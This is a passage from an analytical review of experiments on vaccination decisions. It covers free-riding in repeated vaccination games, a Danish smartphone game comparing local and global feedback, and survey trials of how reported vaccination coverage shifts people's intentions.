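A player's own choice also counts towards coverage. If six of the other nine players in a group of ten vaccinate, a player loses 70 points on average by staying unvaccinated, but only 22.5 by vaccinating, because that brings coverage up to 70%. If seven others vaccinate, the player loses 10 points by staying unvaccinated and 21.5 by vaccinating. For almost every type of player facing a high risk, the best choice is to vaccinate if six others do, but not if seven do. The one exception is an elderly player with severe flu and a vaccine that takes few points, who should still vaccinate if seven others do.

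So self-interested players should vaccinate if they expect six others to do so, and nearly all of them should stop if they expect seven. The students also vaccinated less when others vaccinated more, but their response was far more gradual. A student was 19 percentage points less likely to vaccinate in the next round when the others' vaccination rate was 100% than when it was 0%. For a rise from 40% to 70%, that implies a fall of only about 6 points.

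People responded more strongly to others' vaccinations when the risk was high. In that condition, the predicted probability of vaccinating fell from 83% if none of the others had vaccinated in the previous round to 57% if all of them had. When the risk was low, it fell from 42% to 29%. This makes sense because, when the risk is low, most of the danger is gone once 20% of the group have vaccinated, so further vaccinations make little difference.

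One reason for the weak response may be that the last round's count isn't a reliable forecast. If ten young players all expected the count to repeat, nobody would vaccinate after a round with eight vaccinations, and everybody would vaccinate in the round after that. A player who anticipates this shouldn't react strongly to any single count. The count was also sometimes out of date, since 7 of the 23 counts that students could respond to came just before a change in the price, the risk or the severity of the flu. Some students may also have followed the majority, which would offset part of the free-riding.

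Each time a student had caught the flu earlier in the game, their probability of vaccinating was also about 7 percentage points higher, even though past infections didn't help predict the next round's risk. People who rarely vaccinate catch the flu more often, which by itself would make this association negative, so the true effect may be larger. Burton-Chellew and West similarly found that players in public goods games learn from their own earnings.

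Other people's infections made no clear difference to whether students vaccinated once Ibuka and colleagues adjusted for the vaccination rate. Without that adjustment, students were more likely to vaccinate after a round with many infections. The game calculated the risk of infection from the vaccination rate, so the number of infections and the vaccination rate contain much of the same information. Players who saw only infections might therefore respond to them.

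However, the 19-point fall only shows how students responded to the content of the feedback, not how receiving feedback affected them. All 29 groups received the same kind of feedback, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it would be better to keep the vaccination rate secret. Vaccination was 67% in the first round, before students had seen any feedback, and fell by an average of 14 points in the next two. But students were also getting used to the game, which could have had the same effect.

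The feedback also came from the students' own choices, so groups with many keen vaccinators could make free-riding look weaker than it was. This problem is probably small, because Ibuka and colleagues found no lasting differences between groups beyond those their model already explained.

### How much do groups vaccinate overall?

A smaller experiment gives less support to the idea that people free-ride in response to feedback. In Lockhart's *The Effects of Endowment Size, Heterogeneity and History in a Binary-Choice Experiment* (2014), 60 students at Indiana University played a vaccination-like game in groups of six. They played ten rounds in one group and ten in another, and after each round they learned how many members had chosen the equivalent of vaccinating, which cost 7 units. Players who didn't choose it lost an amount that depended on how many others didn't either. These losses ranged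 from 2.5 to 11.7 units for the two high-loss players in each group and from 2 to 9.4 units for the other four.

High-loss players who started each round with 25 units were more likely to keep vaccinating if few others had done so. But high-loss players who started with 7 units showed no such pattern, and neither did low-loss players. The incentives may have been too weak to produce this pattern. If both high-loss players vaccinated and nobody else did, a low-loss player gained only 0.2 units by not vaccinating, which was worth less than two cents.

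On average, 40% of the students in Lockhart's study vaccinated, or 2.4 in each group of six. That is slightly more than the two expected if players were self-interested, but well below the four that would have been best for the group. About two-thirds of the groups reached four at some point, but none stayed there for more than one round.

The same thing happened in the I-Vax game (short for "interactive vaccination"), which Böhm, Betsch and Korn (2016), in *Selfish-rational non-vaccination*, introduced to study strategic vaccination decisions. Korn (2020), in *Vaccination as social interaction*, reports a version in which 288 people played 20 rounds in fixed groups of 12. The vaccine cost 10 points plus possible side effects, for an expected total of 30, and an infection cost 50 on average. The risk for an unvaccinated player was

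$$1 - \frac{1}{4(1-v)},$$

where $v$ is the share of the group that vaccinated, and zero once that share reached three-quarters.

If four others vaccinate, an unvaccinated player has a 62.5% risk of infection and an expected loss of 31.25 points, so the vaccine is worth buying. If a fifth vaccinates, the expected loss falls to 28.6 points and the vaccine is no longer worth buying. A group of self-interested players therefore settles at five vaccinations and loses 350 points in total. Nine vaccinations would eliminate the disease and reduce the group's loss to 270 points. The groups in Korn's study averaged about six vaccinations and eliminated the disease in only one or two of the 20 rounds.

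The next table compares these fixed groups with the reshuffled groups in Lim and Zhang's study of 384 players in Hong Kong. The predictions for Ibuka and colleagues' game are for groups of ten and come from their risk table.

| Game | Vaccination if players are self-interested | Actual vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and Zhang, $R_0 = 2$, infection costs 8 | 0% | 24% |
| Ibuka and colleagues, low risk | 20–30% | 40% |
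| Lockhart | 33% | 40% |
| Korn | 42% | 51% |
| Lim and Zhang, $R_0 = 2$, infection costs 40 | 52% | 55% |
| Lim and Zhang, $R_0 = 4$, infection costs 16 | 68% | 60% |
| Ibuka and colleagues, high risk | 70–80% | 67% |
| Lim and Zhang, $R_0 = 4$, infection costs 80 | 89% | 74% |

Players vaccinated more than self-interest predicts when the prediction was low, and less when it was high. If concern for others were the main reason for the gap, we would expect more vaccination than predicted in every row. Confused or careless choices would pull all the figures towards 50%, which is roughly what happened. These games differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the evidence of confusion in public goods games.

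Free-riding also does much less damage when the vaccine costs much less than an infection. Lim and Zhang's players paid 5 units for the vaccine, and groups reached herd immunity in 79% of rounds when an infection cost 40 units and in 67% when it cost 80. In Korn's game the vaccine cost more than half as much as an infection, so players had reason to stop vaccinating long before the disease was gone.

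### News about another group

In Korn's experiment, all players learned how many people in their own group had vaccinated. Some also saw a second group's vaccination count, its infection risk and whether it had eliminated the disease. The two groups couldn't infect each other, so this information was useless to a self-interested player, but Korn expected it to create some rivalry and raise vaccination.

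Vaccination averaged 52% with this extra feedback and 50% without it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but each condition had only eight independent observations. The odds of vaccinating could plausibly have been anywhere from 24% lower to 81% higher with the extra feedback, so it may have reduced vaccination, increased it or had no effect.

Korn also gave half of the participants a coloured star whenever their group eliminated the disease and a grey one when it didn't. The others got the same information in a written sentence. The stars raised the odds of vaccinating by an estimated 58% at the start of the game, but the effect faded and was no longer significant by the middle of the game. As in Nikiforakis's public goods experiment, the format of the information affected people's choices, at least at first.

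People respond more to another group's vaccination rate if that group is about to join their own. After the game, 96 of the participants imagined that a group of migrants was joining theirs. They were less willing to vaccinate when more of the newcomers were vaccinated, especially if their own group had a good record of vaccination. Korn chose the newcomers' vaccination rates, so participants' own willingness to vaccinate couldn't have influenced the rates they saw. This is good evidence that people free-ride on others' immunity, although the scenarios were hypothetical.

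People can infer from a vaccination recommendation what others will do. Böhm, Meier and colleagues tested this in a repeated I-Vax game with 288 participants (*Behavioural consequences of vaccination recommendations*). According to the final report on the I-Vax research programme (Böhm, Betsch and colleagues, 2026, *Health Games*), recommending the vaccine only to high-risk players made the others less willing to have it. They may have expected the high-risk players to protect them, or concluded that the vaccine wasn't meant for them.

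But information about others doesn't always encourage selfish choices. *Health Games* also describes a game in which players could take antibiotics for mild illnesses, which helped them recover but made resistance more likely for everyone. Players took far too many antibiotics when they knew nothing about others' choices, and clearly fewer when they did, so disclosing those choices benefited the group. It would be risky to assume the same for vaccines. The smartphone game of Girardini and colleagues is a more direct test because it included rounds without feedback about others.

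### Seeing others vaccinate and expecting them to

The relationship is reversed when experimenters ask players what they think others are doing. In *Altruism and vaccination intentions*, Cucciniello, Pin and colleagues (2021) had 374 students in Italy play 30 rounds of a game with two active players. The safe choice, which represented vaccinating, always earned 5 tokens. The selfish choice earned 10 tokens if the other player chose the safe option, but both players got the worst outcome if both chose the selfish one. After each round, students guessed how many active players elsewhere in the room had made the safe choice, and could earn money for accurate guesses.

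For each additional person they thought had cooperated, students were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to have cooperated themselves. With about 23 students in a session, those who expected everybody to cooperate could be 20 or more percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who expected nobody to. That is about as large as the effect Ibuka and colleagues found, but in the opposite direction. It is also the opposite of what self-interest predicts, since the selfish choice benefits a player only when the other player cooperates.

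These students may have been conditional cooperators, but they made their guesses after choosing, and they couldn't see the choices of the people they were guessing about. Someone who has just cooperated may assume that others are similar, in which case the choice influenced the guess rather than the reverse.

Lockhart describes an earlier one-round version of the Indiana game in which, again, players who expected more of the others to vaccinate were more likely to vaccinate themselves. In the setup that Lockhart later repeated, 73 of 88 forecasts were wrong, and 72 of those overestimated how many others would vaccinate. Feedback would have corrected these overestimates. That should lead free-riders to vaccinate more and conditional cooperators to vaccinate less, so vaccination could rise or fall.

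Surveys that ask people how many of their friends have been vaccinated have the same problem as these guesses. To find out whether people's beliefs about others' vaccination affect their own choices, an experimenter has to change those beliefs.

### When do players vaccinate for others' sake?

In some rounds, Cucciniello and colleagues added a passive player, who made no decisions and represented people who can't be vaccinated, such as newborns. The passive player earned 5 tokens if both active players cooperated but 2 if only one did. The three players together earned 15 tokens if both cooperated and 17 if only one did, so protecting the passive player lowered the group's total.

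Adding this player had no clear effect on cooperation, but students who had previously been passive themselves were more likely to cooperate. The estimated increase was 30 points in the simplest model and 47 in others. Cucciniello and colleagues suggest that the experience of being passive made these students more empathetic.

The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is doubtful. Students took turns being passive, so more of them had been passive by the later rounds, while cooperation fell by 1 to 3 points per round for other reasons. The regression therefore has to separate two large effects that grew together and partly cancelled out. Average cooperation varied only between 35% and 48% across the experiment's conditions. The cleanest comparison would use only the rounds in which half of the active players had already been passive.

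*Health Games* reports that people were more willing to vaccinate for others when messages emphasised how vulnerable those others were, so a passive player on a screen may be too abstract. It also describes an unpublished meta-analysis of 43 studies with 101,720 participants, in which explaining that vaccination protects the community had a small positive effect (0.12 standard deviations). The effect was larger (0.29) when people experienced this protection in an interactive simulation or virtual reality.

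Paying people to care about others also seems to make them more likely to vaccinate. *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives* mentions a simulated flu game in which such an incentive had this effect. In *Exploring and promoting pro-social vaccination* (2016), players took the role of health workers whose vaccination protected only their patients, so they had no selfish reason to vaccinate. Players in South Korea vaccinated more often than players in the United States, partly because they were more likely to see vaccination as a social act. American players vaccinated more when they had to opt out than when they had to opt in.

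Some players already have this concern for others before the game. Montagni, Mabchour and Tzourio (2020), in *Digital Gamification to Enhance Vaccine Knowledge and Uptake*, review the original I-Vax experiment with 180 students, in which players who cared more about others' earnings vaccinated more. Korn found the same, but attitudes to real vaccines predicted choices more strongly, so players apparently weren't thinking only about game points. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of support for vaccination was associated with 73% higher odds of vaccinating in the game.

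Others may see vaccination as a shared obligation. Korn describes three online experiments, published as *Vaccination as a social contract*, in which 1,032 participants played the I-Vax game once and then divided money with others. Participants were less generous towards people who hadn't vaccinated, especially if they had vaccinated themselves. In Ibuka and colleagues' game, players saw only how many people had vaccinated, so they could respond to free-riders only by no longer vaccinating, which would also have put the rest of the group at risk.

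## What happened when a vaccination game moved from local to global feedback?

Girardini and colleagues' smartphone game is the only vaccination experiment found so far that used both local and global feedback. Students vaccinated most when they saw nothing about others, less when they saw figures for the people they had met, and least when they saw figures for everyone in the game. But the order of the conditions was fixed, so the feedback may have had little to do with the drop.

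### A disease that spreads by Bluetooth

The players, 494 first-year students at a Danish university, carried smartphones that used Bluetooth to detect one another within about ten metres. When an infectious student came close to an unprotected one, the unprotected student had a 2.25% chance of catching a fictional disease. The experimenters chose this figure so that each case would infect about three others at the start of an outbreak. Students became infectious about six hours after catching the disease, recovered about 18 hours later, and were then immune for the rest of the round.

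Each of the 12 rounds lasted a week, and immunity didn't carry over between rounds. Students could buy the vaccine in an app at any time, and it gave full protection after about eight hours. They could also read in the app that the disease couldn't spread once 70% of players had vaccinated, and so learn when free-riding would be safe.

| Rounds | Condition | What players learned about others |
|---|---|---|
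| 1–4 | No feedback | Nothing |
| 5–8 | Local feedback | Percentages infected, vaccinated and susceptible among the players they had met the day before |
| 9–12 | Global feedback | The same percentages for all players |

The reports arrived daily from the second day of each round, with a summary of the whole week at the end. Students in all three conditions also learned their own result.

Since the disease passed only between people who met, a self-interested player should find local feedback more useful than global feedback, unless it covers too few people to be reliable. Such small samples were probably common. *Interaction data from the Copenhagen Networks Study* (Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues, 2019) describes contact data from the same student project, in which the phones searched for each other every five minutes. Contacts were far less common at night and at weekends than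 during working hours. A student who met only two other players on a Sunday could only get a local vaccination rate of 0%, 50% or 100% on Monday. The rate also left out friends who weren't in the study.

### When was the vaccine worth buying?

Players started each round with 100 points and paid 10 for the vaccine. It had a 30% chance of causing side effects, which took away 0 to 90 points, 30 on average. An infection also took away 0 to 90 points, but 50 on average.

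The 30-point average can't cover everyone who vaccinated, because even if every side effect had cost the maximum of 90 points, the average across all vaccinated players would have been only $0.3 \times 90 = 27$. If it covers only the players who had side effects, the vaccine cost $10 + 0.3 \times 30 = 19$ points on average and was worth buying when the risk of infection was above $19/50$, or 38%.

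With an $R_0$ of 3, the formula for a seasonal outbreak in an evenly mixed population gives unvaccinated people a 38% risk of infection when 58% of people have vaccinated. Self-interested players should therefore settle at about 58%, but students chose to vaccinate less than half the time. However, a campus doesn't mix evenly and some of the outbreaks died out early, so the actual risk may well have been lower than the formula gives.

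The prizes also gave students a reason to gamble, because the iPads and fitness trackers went only to the players with the most points after all 12 rounds. Someone who vaccinated every week would lose 228 of 1,200 points on average, while someone who never vaccinated and never caught the disease would lose none. For a student trying to win a prize, skipping the vaccine can therefore be the better choice even when the risk of infection is well above 38%. A student who had fallen far behind by week eight had little reason to care about the remaining four weeks.

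### What predicted vaccination from one week to the next?

The first of three analyses predicts whether a player vaccinated in a given round from their choice and result in the previous round. It covers 3,934 decisions by 469 players. Under the model's baseline conditions, without feedback about others, the estimates imply these chances for a typical player:

| What happened to the player last week | Chance of vaccinating this week |
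|---|---|
| Didn't vaccinate, stayed healthy | 16% |
| Didn't vaccinate, caught the disease | 57% |
| Vaccinated, no side effects | 62% |
| Vaccinated, had side effects | 59% |

People who had vaccinated mostly did so again, whether or not they'd had side effects. People who hadn't vaccinated were much more likely to start after catching the disease. Girardini and colleagues call this a rational response to a bad outcome. It may be more rational here than in Ibuka and colleagues' game, where past infections didn't help predict the next round's risk. Students who caught the disease had probably met many people or moved in a group where it was spreading, and either was likely to be true again the following week. A player's own infection was therefore a form of local information, which students had in all 12 rounds.

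In the same analysis, the estimated odds of vaccinating were 0.80 times as high under local feedback (95% interval 0.62 to 1.02) and 0.64 times as high under global feedback (0.49 to 0.84) as in the rounds without feedback about others. The odds are the chance of vaccinating divided by the chance of not vaccinating. A player with a 40% chance of vaccinating without feedback about others would have a chance of about 35% under local feedback and about 30% under global feedback.

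Only the global estimate is statistically significant, but telling whether global and local feedback affect vaccination differently requires comparing them directly. The odds of vaccination under global feedback were about 0.8 times those under local feedback, and Girardini and colleagues don't report an interval for this ratio. Since the two intervals above overlap so much, the data may well be compatible with no difference.

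In a second analysis, Girardini's team tested whether the content of the weekly summary mattered. They added as predictors the shares of vaccinated, infected and susceptible players that each person saw at the end of the previous round. None of these shares was significantly associated with vaccination under either kind of feedback, while the player's own losses and past choice remained strong predictors. The team concluded that participants valued information about themselves much more than information about others.

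That may be true, but the estimates for others' choices are too imprecise to show it. If the shares run from 0 to 1, as the size of the estimates suggests, going from no vaccinated contacts to all vaccinated contacts multiplied the odds of vaccinating by 0.92, with an interval from 0.27 to 3.17. The free-riding in Ibuka and colleagues' low-risk condition, a ratio of about 0.56, is well within that interval, and so is a strong tendency to copy the majority. The interval for infections (0.02 to 431) is so wide that the estimate is useless.

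### Who waited for the daily reports?

Players made 84.4% of all vaccinations on the first day of a round, before the first daily report. This makes sense because the vaccine cost the same all week and protected for longer if bought early. The daily reports, which were the most novel part of the design, could therefore have influenced fewer than one in six vaccinations. The players still unvaccinated on day two were also a selected group, since those keenest to vaccinate had already done so.

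The third analysis estimates these people's hazard of vaccinating, which is the chance that someone who hasn't vaccinated yet does so on a given day. For each additional percentage point in the susceptible share, the hazard was 1.7% higher under local feedback and about 32% higher under global feedback. The shares of vaccinated and infected players again made no significant difference.

The table of estimates also contains a coefficient of −18.67 for global feedback. Because the model includes interactions, this coefficient compares global and local feedback on a day when the shares of susceptible, vaccinated and infected players are all zero. Practically everyone would have to have recovered from the disease by then, so nobody would be left to vaccinate. The coefficient therefore doesn't show that global feedback divided the hazard by more than 100 million, as it would in a model without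 interactions.

To compare the two conditions on a realistic day, one has to add the interaction terms. If $S$, $V$ and $I$ are the percentages of susceptible, vaccinated and infected players, the hazard under global feedback is the hazard under local feedback multiplied by

$$e^{-18.67 \,+\, 0.263S \,-\, 0.067V \,+\, 0.443I}.$$

With 75% susceptible, 20% vaccinated and 1% infected, this gives about 1.1, so the two kinds of feedback hardly differ. With 65% susceptible and the other two shares unchanged, it gives about 0.08. (The methods section states that the data were centred, which would make zero stand for an average day. That can't apply to the shares here, because almost nobody would then have vaccinated after day one under global feedback.)

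A susceptible share 10 percentage points higher goes with an 18% higher hazard of vaccinating under local feedback and a 16-fold higher hazard under global feedback. It is hard to believe that people respond that strongly to a number on a phone. The article describes the global result as a sharp rise in vaccination once about 75% of players were susceptible, but this kind of model assumes an exponential curve, so its steep end isn't evidence of a threshold at 75%.

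The global estimate also has more basic problems. Everyone with global feedback saw the same three percentages on a given day. The model compares players on the same day of the week, so the estimate relies only on differences in global feedback between four rounds. Anything else unusual about one of those weeks, such as a deadline or a party, could produce a steep slope.

The analysis may have created part of the association. It has 2,003 observations from 382 players over eight rounds, which suggests one observation per player per round instead of one per day. The article doesn't specify which day's report represents the week. Suppose it is the last report a player saw before vaccinating or before the round ended, and suppose the global susceptible share falls from 85% on day two to 75% on day seven. A player who vaccinates on day two is then recorded with 85%, and one who never vaccinates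 is recorded with 75%, even if neither looked at the app. High susceptible shares would appear to cause vaccination. This bias would be stronger under global feedback, because the global share can only fall during a week, while the local share also depends on whom a player met. The preprint by Girardini and colleagues links to the data and code, so readers could check this.

Even if the association is real, it isn't clear what players were responding to. Girardini and colleagues suggest that they felt in danger or wanted to protect others. But the model holds the vaccinated and infected shares constant, so a higher susceptible share mostly means fewer people have recovered. Players may simply have seen that the outbreak was far from over.

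A ten-point change among six contacts can easily be chance, so a sensible player should react less to it than to the same change among several hundred people. The slope could therefore be steeper under global feedback even if people don't care more about the whole population than about their contacts.

### Did global feedback cause the drop?

Global feedback always came last, so Girardini and colleagues are right to disclaim any conclusion about average uptake and to call all of their analyses exploratory. However, when they discuss the first analysis, they write that global feedback reduced players' likelihood of vaccinating.

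By week nine, after two months of play, students had learned how often they caught the disease without the vaccine, some had lost any chance of a prize, and the novelty had worn off. Any of these changes could have lowered vaccination in the last four weeks, even if the app had never shown students anything about others.

The regression adjusts for the round number, but this seems to remove only the decline within each four-week block, not the decline from one block to the next. The standard errors make sense only if the rounds count from 1 to 4 within each condition, not from 1 to 12 over the whole game. With a count from 1 to 12, the estimate for global feedback would depend on eight rounds' worth of the trend. The trend has a standard error of 0.05, so this alone would contribute 0.4 to the standard error of the global estimate, but that standard error is only 0.14.

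Within blocks, the odds of vaccinating fell by about 17% per round. If that decline had continued for the whole game, the odds in the global rounds would have been 78% lower than in the corresponding rounds without feedback. They were only 36% lower, so vaccination under global feedback was higher than that trend predicted. This isn't good evidence that global feedback encouraged people to vaccinate, since interest may have faded more slowly later on, or revived briefly whenever the app showed something new. Even the direction of the effect depends on how fast vaccination would have fallen without the feedback, which we can't determine from this experiment.

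In some of the rounds with local feedback, outbreaks also died out by chance because too few players started infected. In the published version, each player had a 1.5% chance of starting a round infected, which gives about seven initial cases among 494 students. (The preprint gives 10% of players, or about 49, which is harder to reconcile with a shortage of initial cases.) After a week with hardly any infections, unvaccinated students would have learned that they could do without the vaccine. This could have lowered vaccination in the following rounds, including the first ones with global feedback. Girardini and colleagues think the problem was minor because vaccination declined steadily and didn't drop suddenly after those rounds. That makes a large effect unlikely, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed in a steady decline.

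### How could an experiment separate scope from time?

The simplest improvement would be to randomise the order. Suppose 50% of players vaccinate in the rounds without feedback, fading interest takes off 5 percentage points in each later block, and global feedback takes off another 3. If half of the players get local feedback first and the other half get global feedback first, the results look like this:

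| | Rounds 5–8 | Rounds 9–12 | Global minus local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local feedback first | 45% | 37% | −8 points |
| Global feedback first | 42% | 40% | +2 points |

An experiment with only the first row would greatly overestimate the effect, but averaging the two rows gives the correct value of −3 points. Players might remember the earlier kind of feedback after the switch, so it would be safer to compare the two groups in rounds 5–8 alone, or to keep each player in one condition throughout, as Charness and colleagues did in their network game. A third group that never gets feedback about others would show whether either kind is better than none.

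One drawback of randomising individual students on one campus is that a student with global feedback who vaccinates also protects friends with local feedback, and friends can look at each other's phones. McCool, Mkandawire and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of local versus global risk and normative information on voluntary quarantine*, plan to deal with this in a similar Bluetooth game. They will record who meets whom for two days, then assign each cluster of people who often meet to a single condition. The disease will spread for three days before anyone gets feedback, so that the researchers can compare each group with its own earlier behaviour.

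Their game also varies information about infections separately from information about others' choices, which Girardini and colleagues changed together. Participants will see the number of infections either among their contacts or in the whole population, and likewise for the number of people who choose to quarantine. Testing all four combinations will let the researchers tell whether the scope of information matters more for risk or for others' choices. They expect local information to have the stronger effect in both cases. They will also pay participants with lottery tickets in proportion to their points, which removes most of the incentive to gamble for the top score.

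The games will run between March and December 2027, but they won't settle the question for vaccination, because players will decide every day whether to quarantine, while vaccinating is a single decision that most students in the Danish game made on day one. The experiment can compare local with global feedback, but it has no parallel group without feedback, since every group will get some information about others.

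The difference between local and global feedback in the Danish game may also be too small for McCool and colleagues to detect. On the scale they use, it was about 0.12 standard deviations. They calculate that about 150 participants are enough to detect a doubling of the odds, but that they would need more than 500 for an effect of 0.15 standard deviations and more than 1,500 for one of about 0.1. They aim for 200 to 500 participants per game, so they could easily miss a difference of that size unless they pool several games.

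In a vaccination version, players should also get the feedback before their first decision of the week, for example by seeing how many others have already booked a vaccination. The experimenters should also infect a fixed number of players at the start of each round, much as Girardini and colleagues recommend, so that fewer outbreaks die out by chance.

The most useful addition would be a condition in which players see a random sample of the population as large as their own set of contacts. Someone who met six players would see the percentages for six players drawn at random. Comparing responses to this sample with responses to the global figures would show the effect of how many people the feedback covers, and comparing them with responses to players' actual contacts would show the effect of who those people are. The second effect could be large because of the friendship paradox. If sociable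 students vaccinate more because they are more likely to catch the disease, local feedback will make vaccination look more common than it is, and free-riders will vaccinate less than they would with accurate information.

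## When does information about others act as a social norm?

In repeated vaccination games, players tend to vaccinate a little less after rounds in which many others did. But people who only read that most others vaccinate usually say they are slightly more willing to do so themselves. These message experiments are much simpler than the games, because participants see one figure about other people and state an intention, and nothing anyone else does afterwards can affect them.

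### What a vaccination rate can mean

A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people in a group do, while an injunctive norm is a belief about what they approve of. The two can differ, as when most drivers on a road are speeding even though most of them think people shouldn't. Lazić (2025), in *Communicating Vaccination Coverage*, takes this distinction from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose theory is that norms influence behaviour directly only when something draws attention to them.

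If you learn that 80% of the people around you get the flu vaccine, you may conclude that vaccinating is normal and that you are unlikely to catch the flu. If you doubt that the vaccine is safe, the figure also suggests that most people looked into it and weren't worried. Economists call this last response herding, which means following others because their choices may reflect something they know.

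Galizzi, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions*, model the first two responses. In the notation of the earlier vaccination rule, a person vaccinates if

$$c_v < x(V)\,c_i + s(V),$$

where $s(V)$ is what it is worth to that person to do the same as the share $V$ who vaccinate. As $V$ rises, the risk of infection $x(V)$ falls but $s(V)$ rises.

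In the earlier example, $R_0$ is 3, the vaccine costs 1 and an infection costs 12, so going without the vaccine costs 3.7 on average at 60% coverage and nothing at 70%. Someone who knows this and doesn't care about fitting in should vaccinate after reading that coverage is 60% but not 70%, while someone for whom fitting in is worth more than 1 should vaccinate in both cases. Galizzi and colleagues predict that willingness to vaccinate first rises with coverage, because of bandwagoning (doing something because others do it), and then falls as free-riding outweighs it.

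### Imagining that your friends vaccinate

They tested this online in 2018 with 1,365 UK adults. Seven groups read a message asking them to imagine that a certain percentage of the people they spent the most time with outside their household normally got the flu vaccine. The percentage ranged from 10% to 95%. A control group read no such message. Participants then rated how likely they were to get vaccinated, from 0 to 100, and could open a map of nearby pharmacies that offered the vaccine.

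The control group's average rating was 41. The table shows how the other groups differed from it:

| Coverage in the message | Rating | Rating, adjusted for personal characteristics | Opened the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | 0 | +12 points |
| 25% | +1 | +2 | +13 points |
| 50% | +3 | +3 | +10 points |
| 65% | +7 | +9 | +15 points |
| 75% | +12 | +10 | +17 points |
| 85% | +10 | +10 | +17 points |
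| 95% | +9 | +10 | +10 points |

Messages reporting coverage of 65% or more clearly raised people's ratings. Galizzi and colleagues find that the effect stops growing above 75% and suggest that free-riding may have begun to offset bandwagoning. They conclude that a message reporting 75% would maximise uptake.

The data don't support such a precise peak. After adjustment, the effect on ratings is practically the same at every level from 65% to 95%, and no two neighbouring levels in that range differ significantly. A plateau can also occur without free-riding. Once two-thirds of your friends do something, it is already normal, and a few more may not make it feel more normal. Some participants may also have found 95% hard to believe, since on average they thought 38% of the people around them got vaccinated. Galizzi and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate bandwagoning from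 free-riding.

Even the message reporting 10% coverage made people 12 percentage points more likely to open the map, although it hardly changed their ratings. The differences between the seven messages' effects on opening the map are small compared with their margins of error. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from disclosure, in which any message about other people's flu vaccinations gets readers interested.

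Galizzi and colleagues also asked participants what share of people would have to vaccinate to protect those who didn't. A free-rider should lose interest in vaccinating once coverage passes that share. The message reporting 75% raised ratings by 15 points among people who thought more than 75% was necessary, but by only 4 among those who thought less was enough. The gap was 8 points for the 95% message and zero for the 85% message.

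This looks like free-riding at two of the three levels, but part of the gap would exist without any message. The group sizes imply that Galizzi and colleagues compared each kind of reader with the entire control group, and people who think high coverage is necessary are keener on vaccination anyway.

People who had guessed a lower rate than the one in the message gave ratings 14 to 18 points higher than the control group when the message reported coverage of 65% or more. Too few people had guessed above those rates for a useful comparison. All of these effects are small compared with that of habit, since participants who had got the flu vaccine the previous season gave ratings 39 points higher than those who hadn't, after adjustment for other characteristics.

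### Expecting others to vaccinate

Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2021), in *The importance of Social Norms against Strategic Effects*, looked for all three responses in a survey of 1,500 Americans shortly before Covid-19 vaccines became available. Participants said whether they planned to get vaccinated and guessed how many other respondents also planned to. They could earn money for accurate guesses.

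Overall, 56% planned to get vaccinated. The share was 26% among people who expected 20–39% of others to do so, 48% among those who expected 40–59%, and 63% among those who expected 60–79%. It levelled off at 70% among those who expected more. Agranov and colleagues conclude that free-riding has a weaker effect than norms and herding combined, though it may explain why the share levels off where herd immunity is most likely.

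But these figures are correlations, as the paper acknowledges, and people may assume that others are like them. Suppose 56 of 100 people plan to get vaccinated for reasons of their own, and 42 of them guess that at least 60% of others will too. Half of the other 44 make the same guess. Then 66% of people with high guesses plan to get vaccinated, compared with 39% of those with low guesses, even though nobody's guess influenced their plans. The survey's figures are about 65% and 42%.

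Agranov and colleagues reply that if people's own plans determined their guesses about others, those who intend to get vaccinated would expect everyone else to do so. That would follow only if people assumed everybody was exactly like them. A mild tendency to assume that others are like oneself is enough to produce the pattern.

The curve also flattens much more for some people than for others. Among participants who expected at least 80% of others to get vaccinated, 87% of male Democrats planned to do so, compared with only 50% of women who weren't Democrats. Both groups expected about the same protection from others, so self-interest alone can't easily explain the gap. Distrust of the vaccine, or friends' disapproval of it, seems at least as likely an explanation.

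To test for herding, the survey asked some participants whether they would take the vaccine if at least 60% of medical experts said they would take it themselves. It asked others the same question with 90%. Planned uptake rose from 53% to 57% in the 60% group and from 58% to 63% in the 90% group. If people treated others' choices as evidence of safety, the 90% figure should have raised uptake by more. The similar increases are some evidence against herding, although participants may have read both figures as "most experts".

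### A true figure in 23 countries

Moehring, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *Providing normative information increases intentions to accept a COVID-19 vaccine*, tested the effect of information about others in a randomised experiment with 484,239 participants recruited through Facebook between October 2020 and March 2021. Some participants read what percentage of people in their country had said in the previous month's survey that they would take a vaccine. Others read a higher figure from the same survey for those who "may" take one, which included people who didn't know. The experiment also randomised whether participants read this before or after stating their own intentions.

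Intentions rose by 0.039 on a five-point scale when people read the higher figure first, and by 0.033 when they read the lower one. The higher figure led 1.6% more people to say they would at least probably accept a vaccine, and 1.9% more to say they definitely would. The effect was largest among people who had previously answered "don't know". Messages about mask-wearing and physical distancing had smaller effects or none, perhaps because people can already see whether others do these things.

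A follow-up survey of 1,350 Americans allows a rough estimate of how such changes in intention affect vaccination. People who said they would probably get vaccinated were 23 points more likely to do so than people who were unsure, and those who said "definitely" were another 17 points more likely. If people whom the message persuaded behaved like everyone else who gave the same answer, the message would lead to about 7 extra vaccinations per 1,000 readers. This is a very small effect, but worthwhile for one sentence of text.

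Moehring and colleagues also found larger effects in countries where the reported figure was higher. This is weaker evidence about how people respond to the content, because countries where many people want the vaccine differ in other ways. It is better to compare the two figures for the same country, since participants were randomly assigned to read one or the other. Their effects differed little, but the wording also changed from "will" to "may", which could have cancelled out the effect of the higher number.

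The message plausibly works by correcting people's mistaken beliefs, but this isn't certain. Participants raised their estimates of how many others would accept a vaccine. But those who had underestimated acceptance didn't respond significantly more than those who had overestimated it. *Vaccine-hesitant people misperceive the social norm of vaccination* reports that hesitant people in Rome strongly underestimated acceptance in the summer of 2021, and that correcting their estimates had no clear effect. Italy introduced its Covid-19 health certificate during the study, which may have hidden an effect.

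Other trials also suggest modest effects. In an experiment with 654 people, summarised by The Communication Initiative, some participants read that 85% of 18-to-30-year-olds planned to take the vaccine and others read that 45% did. The higher figure was only slightly more effective. Evidence on vaccination is also limited compared with the general literature on norms. Only 10 of the 89 health behaviour studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) concern vaccination.

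### Do people say they are free-riding?

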